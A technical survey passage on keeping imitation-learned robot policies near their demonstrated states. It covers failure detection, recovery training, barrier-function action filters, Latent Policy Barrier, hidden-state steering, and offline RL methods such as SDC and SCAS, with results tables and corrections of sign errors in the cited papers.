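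A policy that plans several actions at a time makes a new plan before the old one runs out, and the detector compares the two where they overlap. The plans should nearly agree, so the detector raises an alarm when their mean squared difference exceeds a threshold, which happens in only about one in a thousand time steps of successful runs. A successful run of 1,000 steps would still produce about one false alarm on average.

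The threshold does not indicate how many failures the detector misses. Zheng and colleagues observe that a policy outside the demonstrated states often keeps producing consistent actions without making progress. Their detector would miss such a failure once it was under way, so it has to detect the moment when the plan changes. The direct return also requires a clear path, although the arm could retrace its recent movements instead. If the robot has dropped a cup, moving the arm back will not return the cup to the gripper, but the robot can select an earlier checkpoint that the scene now resembles, if there is one.

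The simplest response to a failure is to try again. *FAR* (2026) adds a retry method that accounts for the failure to a diffusion policy, and reports an average improvement of 16.4 percent over the same policy without it.

Other researchers teach recovery directly. In *RaC* (2025), people demonstrate how to return to a familiar state and correct the mistake, and the robot learns this as another skill. This needs no density estimate or change to the learning method, but it needs many recordings of things going wrong. *EgoRecovery* (2026) collects examples faster by recording people making the recovery movements themselves, which yielded ten times as many usable examples per hour as operating a robot remotely. The robot learns when to correct and by how much from the human recordings, and learns the direction of the movement and how to make contact from robot data.

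Current policies are still weak at recovery. The benchmark *RoboRecover* (2026) starts robots in the middle of a task, after a deviation. Every policy it tested did worse from these states than from the normal start, and a high success rate from the normal start did not guarantee good recovery.

In some tasks, it is too late to correct the robot once it has left the demonstrated states. In *GUARD*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that neither simple retries nor moving back towards familiar states suits a robot hand that is turning a tool in its fingers. They train an action value by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task and a penalty based on an unfamiliarity score. The value therefore reflects how unfamiliar the states after an action are likely to become, and the robot uses it to adjust each action as a frozen cloned policy generates it. Unlike a method that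 tries to increase familiarity at every step, this one can allow the temporary loss of familiarity that some recoveries require.

On four simulated hand tasks, Gupta and colleagues' method succeeded in 96 percent of attempts under normal conditions and 80 percent under disturbances, at least 20 percentage points more than the best alternative in each case. Unlike the density methods, it needs many practice attempts. For each task, the value estimates came from 800 attempts by the cloned policy and 3,600 more by the adjusted one.

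## How can an action be corrected before it leads out of the demonstrated states?

A robot that can predict where an action leads can change the action before taking it, instead of recovering afterwards. Unlike Derivative-Free Recovery, this requires some knowledge of how actions change the state.

### Barrier conditions

Control engineers describe a set of states by a function $h$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Let $\dot h(x,u)$ be the rate at which $h$ changes when the agent takes action $u$ in state $x$. In its simplest form, the *barrier condition* requires

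$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x),$$

where the designer chooses $\alpha>0$. If some available action meets this condition in every state, $h$ is a *control barrier function*. An agent that starts inside the set and always takes such an action never leaves it.

For the car whose driver stayed within 20 centimetres of the lane centre, let $h$ be the distance in centimetres left before that limit, and let $\alpha$ be 0.5 per second. With 10 centimetres left, the car may drift outwards at up to 5 centimetres per second. With 2 centimetres left, it may drift outwards at up to 1 centimetre per second, and at the limit it may not drift outwards at all. If it is already 4 centimetres beyond the limit, it must come back at 2 centimetres per second or faster.

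This example assumes that the agent can set the car's sideways speed directly. A real car has to change its heading first, so if it is close to the limit and pointing outwards, it may have no action that satisfies the condition. A valid $h$ must therefore also depend on the heading, so that the set it describes is control-invariant.

An action filter uses the condition to correct a policy at each step. If the policy is the cloned policy $\pi_c$, the filter solves

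$$\min_u\;\lVert u-\pi_c(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

The objective of this optimisation problem keeps the action close to the cloned one, and the constraint keeps the state inside the set. When the action affects the state's rate of change linearly, a computer can solve the problem about a thousand times per second.

The filter changes the cloned action as much as the condition requires, with no fixed limit. If the cloned action moves the car outwards at 8 centimetres per second with only 2 centimetres left, the filter has to reduce that speed by 7 centimetres per second. If a band around the cloned action allowed a change of only 5, no action would satisfy both constraints, and the designer would have to decide which one to relax.

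### Learning the barrier from demonstrations

Demonstrations provide examples of states inside the set but none outside it. Castañeda and colleagues use a cloned policy to generate the missing examples. At each demonstrated state, they draw random actions and keep those that have low probability under the cloned policy. They use a learned dynamics model to predict the state one time step after each of these actions, and label that state as outside the set. They then train a neural network $h$ to be positive on the demonstrated states, negative on the generated ones, and consistent with the barrier condition for every recorded state-action pair.

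The labels can be wrong, because an unusual action lasting a twentieth of a second may lead to an ordinary state. Training encourages the condition only at individual points, so Castañeda and colleagues don't guarantee that the system stays inside.

They tested the filter on two simulated tasks with camera images as input. In one, a round robot crossed a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the other, a car drove through a corridor with four right-angled turns. The controllers were deliberately naive. The robot's headed straight for its goal, and the car's always drove straight ahead. For comparison, they also tested a filter that limited only the actions, by choosing the nearest one that was likely enough under the cloned policy.

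| Filter | Room: time in collision | Room: total correction | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: total correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0 | 81% | 0 |
| Barrier on states | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Strictest limit on actions | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |

For the room, time in collision includes time outside the room's limits. The total correction is the sum of the squared changes to the controller's actions. The barrier prevented more collisions with smaller corrections, even though it worked from images and the action filter had access to the system's true state. A barrier can ignore unusual actions that don't lead to danger, while an action limit has to intervene whenever the controller does something the demonstrator would not. The comparison slightly favours the barrier, because the action filter checked only 200 random actions and let the controller's own action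 through if none qualified.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, find the states outside the demonstrations by assuming that the demonstrator follows a known controller except where doing so would be unsafe. States that this controller would visit but the demonstrator avoids count as unsafe. In four simulated systems, the resulting filter did better than two earlier ones, including Castañeda and colleagues', and about as well as one trained with correct safety labels. The method needs a known controller and known dynamics, and it also treats states as unsafe if the demonstrator avoids them only out of preference.

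*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither recorded actions nor a known controller. The robot practises, and training treats the expert's states as safe and the robot's as unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. It becomes less accurate as the robot improves, because a good imitator visits the same states as the expert.

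### A filter based on what the camera can see

Ahmed and colleagues apply an action filter directly to cloned policies on a robot arm with a camera at its wrist. Their set contains the arm positions from which the camera can see the goal object and the policy can recognise what it sees. They score each arm position $x$ by

$$h(x)=\mathrm{FOV}(x)\cdot\mathrm{RECOG}(x).$$

The first factor measures the goal's visibility. It is 1 when the goal is at the centre of the image, decreases as the goal nears the edge, and is 0 when the goal is out of view. Computing it requires the goal's position and the camera's geometry.

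The second factor measures how familiar the view is. Ahmed and colleagues use Gaussian splatting to build a three-dimensional model of the scene from the demonstration images, then render what the camera would see from positions that no demonstration reached. The policy's own image encoder turns each rendered view into a list of 512 numbers called an *embedding*. The factor is $e^{-D^2/2}$, where $D$ is the distance of this embedding from the average demonstration embedding, relative to how much the demonstration embeddings vary in each direction.

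Ahmed and colleagues assume that the arm can move in any direction from any position, so that a movement back into the set is always available. That is reasonable for a slow arm in open space but not for a car. The filter then picks the movement $u$ closest to the cloned action $\pi(x)$, subject to a condition that the paper prints as

$$\nabla h(x)^\top u\;\le\;\alpha\,h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. This condition contradicts the paper's requirement that $h$ increase at the edge of the set. At the edge $h$ is zero, so the printed condition allows only movements that lower $h$ or leave it unchanged. Inside the set, it limits how fast the arm may move to safer positions but not how fast it may leave. For example, with $h=0.2$ and $\alpha=1$, it accepts a movement that lowers $h$ by 0.5 per second and takes the arm out of the set in less than half a second.

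The condition should read $\nabla h(x)^\top u\ge-\alpha h(x)$, which matches the barrier conditions in the other papers. A missing minus sign in front of the gradient would explain the difference. The filtered arms stayed inside the set in the experiments, so the software presumably used the correct condition.

A second problem is that neither factor is ever negative, so their product isn't either. Ahmed and colleagues define the set as all positions with $h(x)\ge0$, which by this formula includes every position, even those from which the goal is invisible. Their text assigns negative values to positions that fail either test, but the formula does not produce any. Subtracting a threshold $c$ would fix this:

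$$h(x)=\mathrm{FOV}(x)\cdot\mathrm{RECOG}(x)-c.$$

With $c=0.3$, a visibility of 0.9 and a familiarity of 0.8 give $h=0.42$, which is inside. If the familiarity drops to 0.2, $h$ is $-0.12$, which is outside. The paper gives no value for $c$, and choosing one is harder than this example suggests. The average of $D^2$ over the demonstrations is the number of dimensions, 512. An image at that distance gets a familiarity of about $10^{-111}$, although the paper states that familiar views score close to 1. A working version therefore has to rescale the distance as well as choose $c$.

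Even the corrected filter cannot help once the goal is out of view. Visibility is then 0 at all nearby positions, so $h$ is constant there and its gradient does not indicate a way back.

In simulation, the arm had to lift a cube. The physical robot, a Franka arm, had to pick up a piece of candy and drop it into a bin. Both tasks also had a cluttered version with similar-looking objects nearby. Ahmed and colleagues tested a standard diffusion policy and a variant called Crossway Diffusion Policy. These are the success rates from their largest sets of attempts, 120 in simulation and 50 on the real arm:

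| Setting | Diffusion policy: alone | Diffusion policy: filtered | Crossway: alone | Crossway: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, clean | 68% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Simulation, cluttered | 80% | 92% | 50% | 79% |
| Real arm, clean | 70% | 85% | 60% | 87% |
| Real arm, cluttered | 68% | 86% | 59% | 84% |

The gains were larger under disturbances. When the simulated arm started from an unfamiliar position, was knocked off course and faced a new object, the filter raised the diffusion policy's success rate from 35 to 89 percent. On the real arm, the Crossway policy improved from 42 to 84 percent under the same conditions.

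In the clean simulation, the unfiltered diffusion policy succeeded in 40 percent of 60 attempts but 70 percent of another 100, a larger gap than chance would normally produce. The size of the filter's gain over this baseline is therefore uncertain, but all eight comparisons in the table favour the filter.

### Latent Policy Barrier

Sun and Song's method, Latent Policy Barrier, measures distance to the demonstrations in the embedding space of the policy's image encoder and corrects the action while the policy is still generating it. The method has no explicit function $h$ and does not require object positions.

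The method builds on a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action plan. At each of up to 100 steps, a network predicts the noise left in the plan, and the policy removes some of it.

Sun and Song train this policy on demonstrations only and then freeze its image encoder. The encoder turns each demonstration image into an embedding, and the robot stores them all. If $z$ is the embedding of a new image and $z^{\mathrm{NN}}$ is the nearest stored one, the unfamiliarity score is

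$$\delta(z)=\lVert z-z^{\mathrm{NN}}\rVert^2.$$

A separate network, the dynamics model $d$, takes the current embedding and a plan and predicts the embedding that will result. Its training data must include what happens when things go slightly wrong, which demonstrations rarely show. Sun and Song therefore save copies of the policy at intervals during its training and let each copy attempt the task. For hanging a tool on a frame, five copies made 30 attempts each. Failed attempts are as useful as successful ones because the dynamics model is trained only to predict the results of actions, not to imitate them.

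At run time, the robot works as follows:

1. It computes the score $\delta$ of the current image.
2. If the score is at most a threshold $\tau$, it executes the policy's plan unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the policy generates a plan as usual until about the last ten steps.
4. At each remaining step, the dynamics model predicts where the unfinished plan leads, and the robot computes how changes to the plan would alter the score of that predicted state.
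5. It adjusts the predicted noise so that the plan moves towards a lower score.

If $A$ is the unfinished plan and $\epsilon(A)$ the predicted noise in it, the adjustment at step $k$ is

$$\hat\epsilon(A)=\epsilon(A)+\eta\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla_A\,\delta\big(d(z,A)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction and $\bar\alpha_k$ is a constant that depends on how much noise remains. The paper has a minus sign before the second term, which is probably another printing error. The policy subtracts the predicted noise, so a minus sign would push the plan towards unfamiliar states. A plus sign matches the paper's description and its plots, in which the scores fall during corrections.

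Suppose the embedding were simply a car's offset from the lane centre. If the plan leads to an offset of 50 centimetres and the nearest recorded offset is 20, the score is $30^2=900$. If steering slightly further left would reduce the offset to 40, the score would fall to $20^2=400$, so the correction shifts the plan to the left. The slope of a squared distance grows with the distance, so this correction doesn't fade far from the data, unlike the one in density-based recovery. This advantage lasts only as long as the dynamics model's predictions remain accurate there.

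The correction looks ahead, but the decision to correct depends on the current image, so a robot still below the threshold $\tau$ will execute a plan even if it leads out of the demonstrated states. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to trigger the correction before the robot leaves those states.

### How well Latent Policy Barrier works

Sun and Song compared the method with plain cloning and with a policy retrained on the demonstrations plus all successful attempts by the saved copies. For most tasks they used a fifth of the available demonstrations, about 40 per task. Each success rate is the average for three versions of the policy over 50 new starting arrangements.

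| Simulated task | Plain cloning | Retrained on successes | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a square nut | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport with two arms | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Hanging a tool | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Ten tasks with spoken-style instructions | 65% | 71% | 75% |

Retraining on successful attempts achieves over half of the improvement on every task except hanging a tool, and all of it on fitting a nut. Unlike Latent Policy Barrier, it needs someone or something to judge which attempts succeeded. On the tool task, even successful attempts probably contain clumsy movements that the retrained policy copies. Retraining on all attempts, including failures, performed worse than plain cloning on every task.

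Latent Policy Barrier's advantage over the other methods was largest with few demonstrations. On the tool task, it was clear with up to about 60 percent of the full dataset and shrank as the dataset approached its full size. More practice attempts also helped the dynamics model, up to about 300. When Sun and Song added random noise to the actions in the transport task, Latent Policy Barrier lost less of its success rate than the other methods.

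Several tests each changed one component. One replaced the gentle adjustment with direct optimisation of the plan, which searches for the actions with the lowest predicted score without the constraint of the diffusion policy. Success fell to 26 percent on the tool task, slightly below plain cloning, and to 73 percent on the transport task. Pursuing familiar states without staying close to familiar actions thus removed most of the benefit. Sun and Song suggest that this search produces actions on which neither the policy nor the dynamics model was trained.

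The choice of embedding mattered as much. With an encoder trained to reconstruct images instead of choosing actions, the policy fitted the nut 47 percent of the time, which is worse than plain cloning. Two images can be similar in most of their pixels and still require different actions, and an encoder trained to choose actions is more likely to separate them. A large general-purpose image encoder came closer to the performance of the action-trained encoder, at 61 percent.

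The robot corrects too seldom if $\tau$ is too high. If $\tau$ is too low, the robot corrects constantly and can get stuck, as it did when inserting a hook into its base. This can happen because the nearest demonstrated state is not necessarily further along in the task.

Sun and Song tested the correction on a physical robot, using an existing policy for placing a cup on a saucer that Song and other researchers had trained on 1,447 demonstrations for an earlier project. The correction made no difference when the cup and saucer were in view at the start. When neither was in view, the corrected policy did much better than the policy alone. In one example, the corrected robot tilted its camera down until the table was in view, while the uncorrected one moved the wrong way until its joints reached their limit. In a second task, looping a belt around two pulleys, the correction raised the number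 of successes from 22 to 30 out of 40 attempts. The dynamics model for this task used 400 practice attempts, twice the number of demonstrations.

*Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable independent comparison, on four other simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each. Averaged over the last three saved versions of each policy, the method succeeded in 43 percent of attempts, compared with 35 percent for a plain diffusion policy. It did worse than the plain policy at picking up a cube, with 46 percent success against 52. When the best saved version was used for each task, the plain policy did better overall, with 48 percent against 45. The plain policy's performance varied much more between versions, so part of the benefit may be that the correction makes up for a poorly chosen version. The researchers were proposing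 a competing method, though they used Sun and Song's published software and settings.

Their own method generates the plan and the predicted image together. At each step, it uses the unfinished plan to update the predicted image and the image to update the plan, until the two agree. It averaged 69 percent on the same tasks. When the researchers corrupted its initial prediction in the cube task, it still succeeded in 88 to 93 percent of attempts, because later steps replaced the faulty prediction. The method does not try to stay near demonstrated states, so its success does not show whether that constraint is necessary.

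### When avoiding a person causes the drift

In *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, a safety manoeuvre takes the robot out of the demonstrated states, rather than its own errors or a push as in the earlier cases. The robot arm shares its workspace with people, and sensors on its surface detect anything that comes close, including glass and objects hidden from the camera. A low-level controller follows the policy's planned path but steers the arm away from any obstacles. The 100 demonstrations contain no obstacles, so each time the arm evades a person, it is likely to enter states for which the policy has no examples.

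The researchers use Latent Policy Barrier to bring the arm back but train the dynamics model on different data. Saved copies of the policy attempt a pick-and-place task while an obstacle approaches at unpredictable moments. The controller evades the obstacle, and once it has gone, the policy tries to continue. A person guides the arm only if the policy gets stuck. The dynamics model learns from these recordings how to get from an evasive position back to the task, but the policy and the stored demonstration embeddings do not change.

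In a test of the recovery alone, the arm started in eight positions typical of the end of an evasion, with ten attempts from each. The policy alone completed the task in 25 percent of attempts. Adding the original form of Latent Policy Barrier raised this to 64 percent, and using the new training data raised it to 91 percent. The dynamics model has to cover the particular ways the robot will leave the demonstrations, and a half-trained policy's mistakes only partly substitute for real evasions.

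In one plotted attempt without correction, the unfamiliarity score eventually fell from above the threshold of 10 to about 8 and stayed there, but the robot never finished the task. A score below the threshold therefore does not mean that the policy can continue.

The two safety mechanisms also work independently. The unfamiliarity score triggers the recovery even if a person is still in the way, so the recovery may steer the plan back towards that person. The low-level controller then has to keep the arm away from them. It reacts more strongly as obstacles get closer, so it can override the plan, but the arm may make no progress until the person leaves.

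### Correcting the policy's internal state

Another approach corrects an action by changing the numbers from which the policy computes it, while leaving the robot where it is. *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (Lee, 2026) replays the demonstrations through a frozen policy and records the output of a middle layer, a list of 512 numbers called a *hidden state*. At run time, the method moves each new hidden state closer to the pattern of the recorded ones, and the remaining layers compute the action from the result.

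For the nut-fitting task, Lee recorded about 27,000 hidden states. Just 29 directions accounted for 90 percent of their variation, but those directions differed between groups of similar states. The method therefore learns a reversible, curved coordinate system in which each coordinate $i$ has its own typical variance $a_i$ across the demonstrations. It multiplies each coordinate by

$$\frac{a_i}{a_i+\beta}$$

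and converts the result back into a hidden state. With $\beta=0.3$, a coordinate with a variance of 3 keeps 91 percent of its value, while one with a variance of 0.01 keeps only 3 percent. Variation that was common in the demonstrations survives, and variation that was rare largely disappears.

Lee tested the method on four simulated tasks by adding noise to the policy's observations. The columns below show success rates, with the last column for simply averaging the policy's recent actions.

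| Task | No correction | Hidden-state steering | Action averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a square nut | 40% | 52% | 58% |
| Transport with two arms | 37% | 41% | 56% |
| Moving a can | 55% | 62% | 57% |
| Making coffee | 67% | 73% | 61% |

Steering helped on every task, but action averaging did better on two of them. Combining the methods worked best on those two tasks but did worse than steering alone on the others. Without noise, however, steering lowered success on the transport task from 45 to 36 percent.

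In Lee's experiments, a literal projection, which replaced each hidden state with the nearest recorded one, lowered the success rate at fitting the nut from 40 to 25 percent with noise and from 79 to 54 percent without it. The differences between the current situation and the nearest demonstration are partly noise, but they also contain information the policy needs to act correctly.

Another experiment shows why gentler steering also has limits. When Lee added noise at every step to only the 29 coordinates with the most variation, success at fitting the nut was 48 percent, compared with 75 percent when only the other 483 were disturbed. The most harmful noise is therefore in the coordinates that the method changes least.

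The tests added noise to what the policy observed, so the robot was often in a more ordinary situation than its observations suggested. But if a push has moved the robot, making its hidden state look more ordinary could hide the displacement that the policy needs to correct. The risk is the same as giving a driving policy an offset of 20 centimetres when the car is 90 centimetres off centre. Lee also notes that a hidden state can fit the demonstrations and still belong to the wrong stage of the task.

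### What each method needs and how it can fail

| Method | Needs besides demonstrations | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Castañeda and colleagues | a dynamics model, learned from the same recordings | labels harmless unusual states as outside |
| Ahmed and colleagues | camera geometry, the goal's position and a 3D model of the scene | the goal is visible but the robot cannot grasp it, or the goal is out of view |
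| Sun and Song | a dynamics model and 150 or more practice attempts for most tasks | returns to the wrong stage of the task, or cannot correct a large deviation |
| *Interactive Diffusion Policy* | the same kind of model, proximity sensors, and recorded evasions with human help | reaches familiar states without making progress |
| Lee | access to the policy's internal layers | hides a real displacement from the policy |

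Three of these methods rely on a learned dynamics model, which tends to be least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the robot needs it most. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that filters built on such models can confidently classify a dangerous, unfamiliar situation as safe. Their filter treats high model uncertainty as a hazard and plans ahead to avoid it.

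Planning ahead is probably important. Castañeda and colleagues also tested a filter that rejected an action only if several dynamics models disagreed about its immediate effect. It hardly reduced collisions, and the robot in the room still spent 43 to 44 percent of its time in collision. The robot may have no good action left by the time the models disagree about the next step, or the models may keep agreeing as it moves steadily towards a wall.

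*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that measures its prediction errors while the robot operates and evaluates each action against the worst outcome consistent with recent errors. It was safer than existing filters in simulation and on hardware. The benefit depends on recent errors predicting the next one reasonably well, which they may not do when the situation changes suddenly.

Finally, a filter needs an $h$ that has the correct sign and changes gradually. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that common ways of learning safety functions from images produce ones unsuitable for the smallest-correction filter. If the function that marks failures is steep, the safety function computed from it can be steep too, which makes small corrections hard to calculate. With a smoother function, their filter completed tasks twice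 as often as earlier filters that switched abruptly between the policy and a safety controller.

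## Can a policy be trained to return to demonstrated states by itself?

A robot that corrects its actions at run time has to predict their results at every step. Designers can do that work during training instead, so that the policy learns in advance how to respond just outside the demonstrated states. No recording shows what to do in those states, so researchers create them by adding noise to recorded ones.

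### Learning to return from noisy states

Suppose a recording shows a car 10 centimetres left of the lane centre and, one step later, 9 centimetres left of it. Noise turns the first position into 25 centimetres. If the policy learned to repeat the driver's action there, the car would move inwards by 1 centimetre and keep the extra 15. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, have the policy aim for the driver's next position instead. Their method, SDC, repeats these steps during training:

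1. It takes a recorded state $s$ and adds noise, $\hat s=s+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ comes from a standard bell curve and $\sigma$ is a small constant.
2. The policy $\pi$ chooses an action in $\hat s$.
3. A dynamics model $M$, fitted to the recordings, predicts the state that follows.
4. A second model $U$ looks only at the original state $s$ and proposes next states that the demonstrator might have reached from it.
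5. Training adjusts the policy so that the states from step 3 resemble those from step 4.

If the policy steers parallel to the lane at 25 centimetres, the car ends 16 centimetres from the driver's next position. If the policy can shift the car inwards by at most 5 centimetres per step, the car can get no closer than 11 centimetres to that position. Training therefore favours steering inwards even though one step cannot complete the return.

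The policy also has to earn reward, so the full objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s)),\,U(s)\big)\big]\le\eta.$$

Here $Q$ is the action value, and both averages are over the recorded states. MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, computed here from four samples from each model. The threshold $\eta$ is the largest average discrepancy allowed, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.05. The dynamics model stays fixed during this stage and is used only to calculate how a change in the action would change the next state.

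SDC does not prevent extrapolation error in the value estimates, so Zhang and colleagues add conservative Q-learning (CQL), an existing method that lowers the estimated values of the policy's actions relative to those of recorded actions.

Small deviations are hard to avoid even at the start of a task. One standard dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, contains a million transitions but only about 1,000 starting states. Each starting state is made up of 17 randomly varied numbers, so a new attempt will almost certainly begin in a state that isn't in the dataset.

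### How well State Deviation Correction works

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a two-dimensional map, where an agent had to get past an obstacle to a goal. The map's vertical coordinate ran from −1 to 1. Recordings started at 0.8 or below, and tests started between 0.8 and 0.9. SDC did far better than CQL alone and BEAR, which both produced agents that kept choosing the demonstrator's usual actions and failed to reach the goal. SDC also failed when the noise was very small, because the policy had no practice in unfamiliar states. With a lot of noise, the target was too far from the predicted state to be a useful guide.

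On the simulated walking robots, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. When 90 percent of HalfCheetah's data came from random actions, SDC scored 70 and CQL scored 35. But on the two-legged Walker2d with 60 percent random data, SDC scored lower than CQL, 66 to 82.

Over the twelve walking datasets that later work also used, Zhang and colleagues' scores add up to 726 for SDC and 628 for CQL. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) reran SDC in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or outside the data). SDC's total was 715, against a published 709 for CQL, so its lead on these tasks had nearly disappeared. They used version 2 of the datasets, which may explain why CQL did so much better than before. SDC still had a clear lead, 289 to 218, on six maze tasks in which a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal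 and earns a reward only on arrival.

### When the nearest demonstrated state is a poor destination

Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car out from behind a slow lorry and into an empty lane. SDC would train the policy to steer back behind the lorry, because that is where the driver went next. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a mechanical return may not be the best behaviour. They propose a less cautious objective that subtracts the expected reward of the next action, $R^\pi(\hat s)$, from the penalty:

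$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[D\big(M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s)),\,U(s)\big)-R^\pi(\hat s)\big],$$

where $D$ is a distance between distributions. Their algorithm only approximates this objective. It uses a model that infers which action would lead from the noisy state to the recorded next state, and raises that action's estimated value.

The reward for one step is a short-sighted guide, so Mao and colleagues use the value of the next state instead. Their method, SCAS, starts from the distribution $N(s'\mid s)$ of next states in the data and shifts it towards the more valuable ones:

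$$N^*(s'\mid s)=\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}\,N(s'\mid s)}{Z(s)}.$$

$V(s')$ is the value of the next state, $\alpha$ sets how strongly value affects the probabilities, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A next state that never follows $s$ in the data keeps a probability of zero, however valuable it seems. So SCAS chooses the better of the demonstrated destinations, and it can send the car into the empty lane only if some driver went there from the same state.

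The practical version needs neither $N^*$ nor SDC's second model, because it can draw pairs of consecutive states $(s,s')$ directly from the recordings. It trains the policy to maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\lVert M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term trains the policy to seek reward. The second penalises the squared distance between the predicted next state and the recorded one, giving more weight to recorded transitions that led to more valuable states. The coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The paper omits the minus sign before the second term, but the derivation requires it. Without the minus sign, the objective would reward the policy for ending up far from the demonstrations.

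Suppose two next states 20 centimetres apart follow $s$ equally often, and one is worth 0.4 more than the other. With $\alpha=5$, the setting that Mao and colleagues use, the better state gets $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much weight. The penalty is smallest between the two, about 2.4 centimetres from the better state. With $\alpha=0$, the minimum would be halfway between them, where no driver went. Weighting by value therefore reduces the averaging problem of squared error but does not remove it.

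SCAS also works without CQL. The noise added to a recorded state is sometimes close to zero. The penalty then favors an action that leads from this almost unchanged state to a recorded next state, which also discourages undemonstrated actions. Mao and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, the penalty alone is best satisfied by a policy that takes only demonstrated actions in demonstrated states. The proof doesn't cover noisy states or neural networks, but in experiments SCAS's value estimates stayed close to its policy's actual returns, while SDC's estimates without CQL diverged early in training.

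### Results of SCAS

The table shows total scores on the benchmark. TD3+BC penalises the squared distance from recorded actions, and IQL learns values from recorded actions only.

| Method | 12 walking datasets | 6 maze datasets | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 473 | 124 | 30 min |
| TD3+BC | 699 | 120 | 60 min |
| CQL | 709 | 218 | 250 min |
| IQL | 719 | 392 | 100 min |
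| SDC | 715 | 289 | 420 min |
| SCAS | 810 | 411 | 140 min |

SCAS used the same settings for every dataset, while Mao and colleagues tuned SDC for each one. SCAS scored 95 points more than SDC on the walking tasks, but about 83 of those points came from one robot, the one-legged Hopper. The two methods were nearly equal overall on the other two robots. On a second benchmark, with narrower data from more cautious policies, SCAS scored 549, compared with 547 for the best earlier method.

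Performance in the mazes was much worse when training did not favour valuable states ($\alpha=0$). It was also worse with $\alpha=10$, probably because a few transitions then dominated the training. SCAS still did well on most tasks with $\lambda=1$, which removes the reward-seeking term. But the weights still depend on learned values, so even this version needs recordings with rewards.

Mao and colleagues tested recovery in two ways. In one, they added strong noise to the robot's actions for a varying number of steps. SCAS outperformed TD3+BC, CQL and SDC at every level of disturbance and lost less of its score than they did.

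In the other test, an agent had to reach a goal in a rectangular field of 3 by 5 units. Mao and colleagues deleted every transition that touched one quarter of the field, then started the agent inside that quarter. SCAS took an average of 23 steps to get out, compared with 38 for IQL, and its final score was 572, compared with 335. This is closer to a direct test of return, because the agent starts in a region without data instead of having to be knocked into one.

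### Leaving the action free

SDC and SCAS evaluate an action in a noisy state by the state it leads to. Evaluating actions this way can also replace the action constraint in demonstrated states. In the grid below, an agent can move up, down, left or right. One recording goes from A through B to C and ends there. Another goes from D through E to the goal.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
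| **Top row** | A | B | C |
| **Middle row** | D | E | goal |
| **Bottom row** | never visited | hole, never visited | never visited |

No recording contains a move down, so an agent restricted to recorded state-action pairs, as in the tabular form of BCQ, can never get from the top row to the goal. But moving down from B leads to E, a demonstrated state from which the recorded move right reaches the goal. Simply allowing more actions would be dangerous, because moving down from E leads into the hole. Requiring the next state to be a demonstrated one allows the move down from B but not the move down from E.

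Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a learning rule on this. They estimate the value $Q(s,s')$ of moving from one state to another, and move each estimate towards

$$r(s,s')+\gamma\max_{s''}Q(s',s''),$$

where $s''$ must be in the data and *reachable* from $s'$, meaning that some action leads there in one step. In their own test, a 10-by-10 maze with four recordings, the action constraint led to the goal from only 11 of the 57 recorded states. The state constraint led there from all 57.

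Hepburn and colleagues prove that if every action has a fixed result, their rule never produces a worse policy than the action constraint. It also needs less data to find the best policy. For example, with 100 states and four actions, the recordings have to cover the 100 states instead of all 400 combinations of state and action.

This requires knowing which states are reachable. In the maze, Hepburn and colleagues supplied this information. For robots, they trained one model to infer the action that leads from one state to another and a second model to predict that action's result. They counted a state as reachable if the predicted result was close enough to it. Both models learned from the same recordings, so they may both be wrong about an action that nobody has tried. For example, both could fail to account for a thin wall between B and E.

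StaCQ, the neural-network version, scored 813 on nine walking datasets, over 200 points more than BCQ. SCAS scored 765 on the same datasets in Mao and colleagues' tests. In the mazes, StaCQ scored 310, about 100 points less than SCAS. A state constraint also does not teach the policy how to recover once something has pushed the agent outside the demonstrated states. The theory treats every undemonstrated state as the end of the task, and the training covers only recorded starting points.

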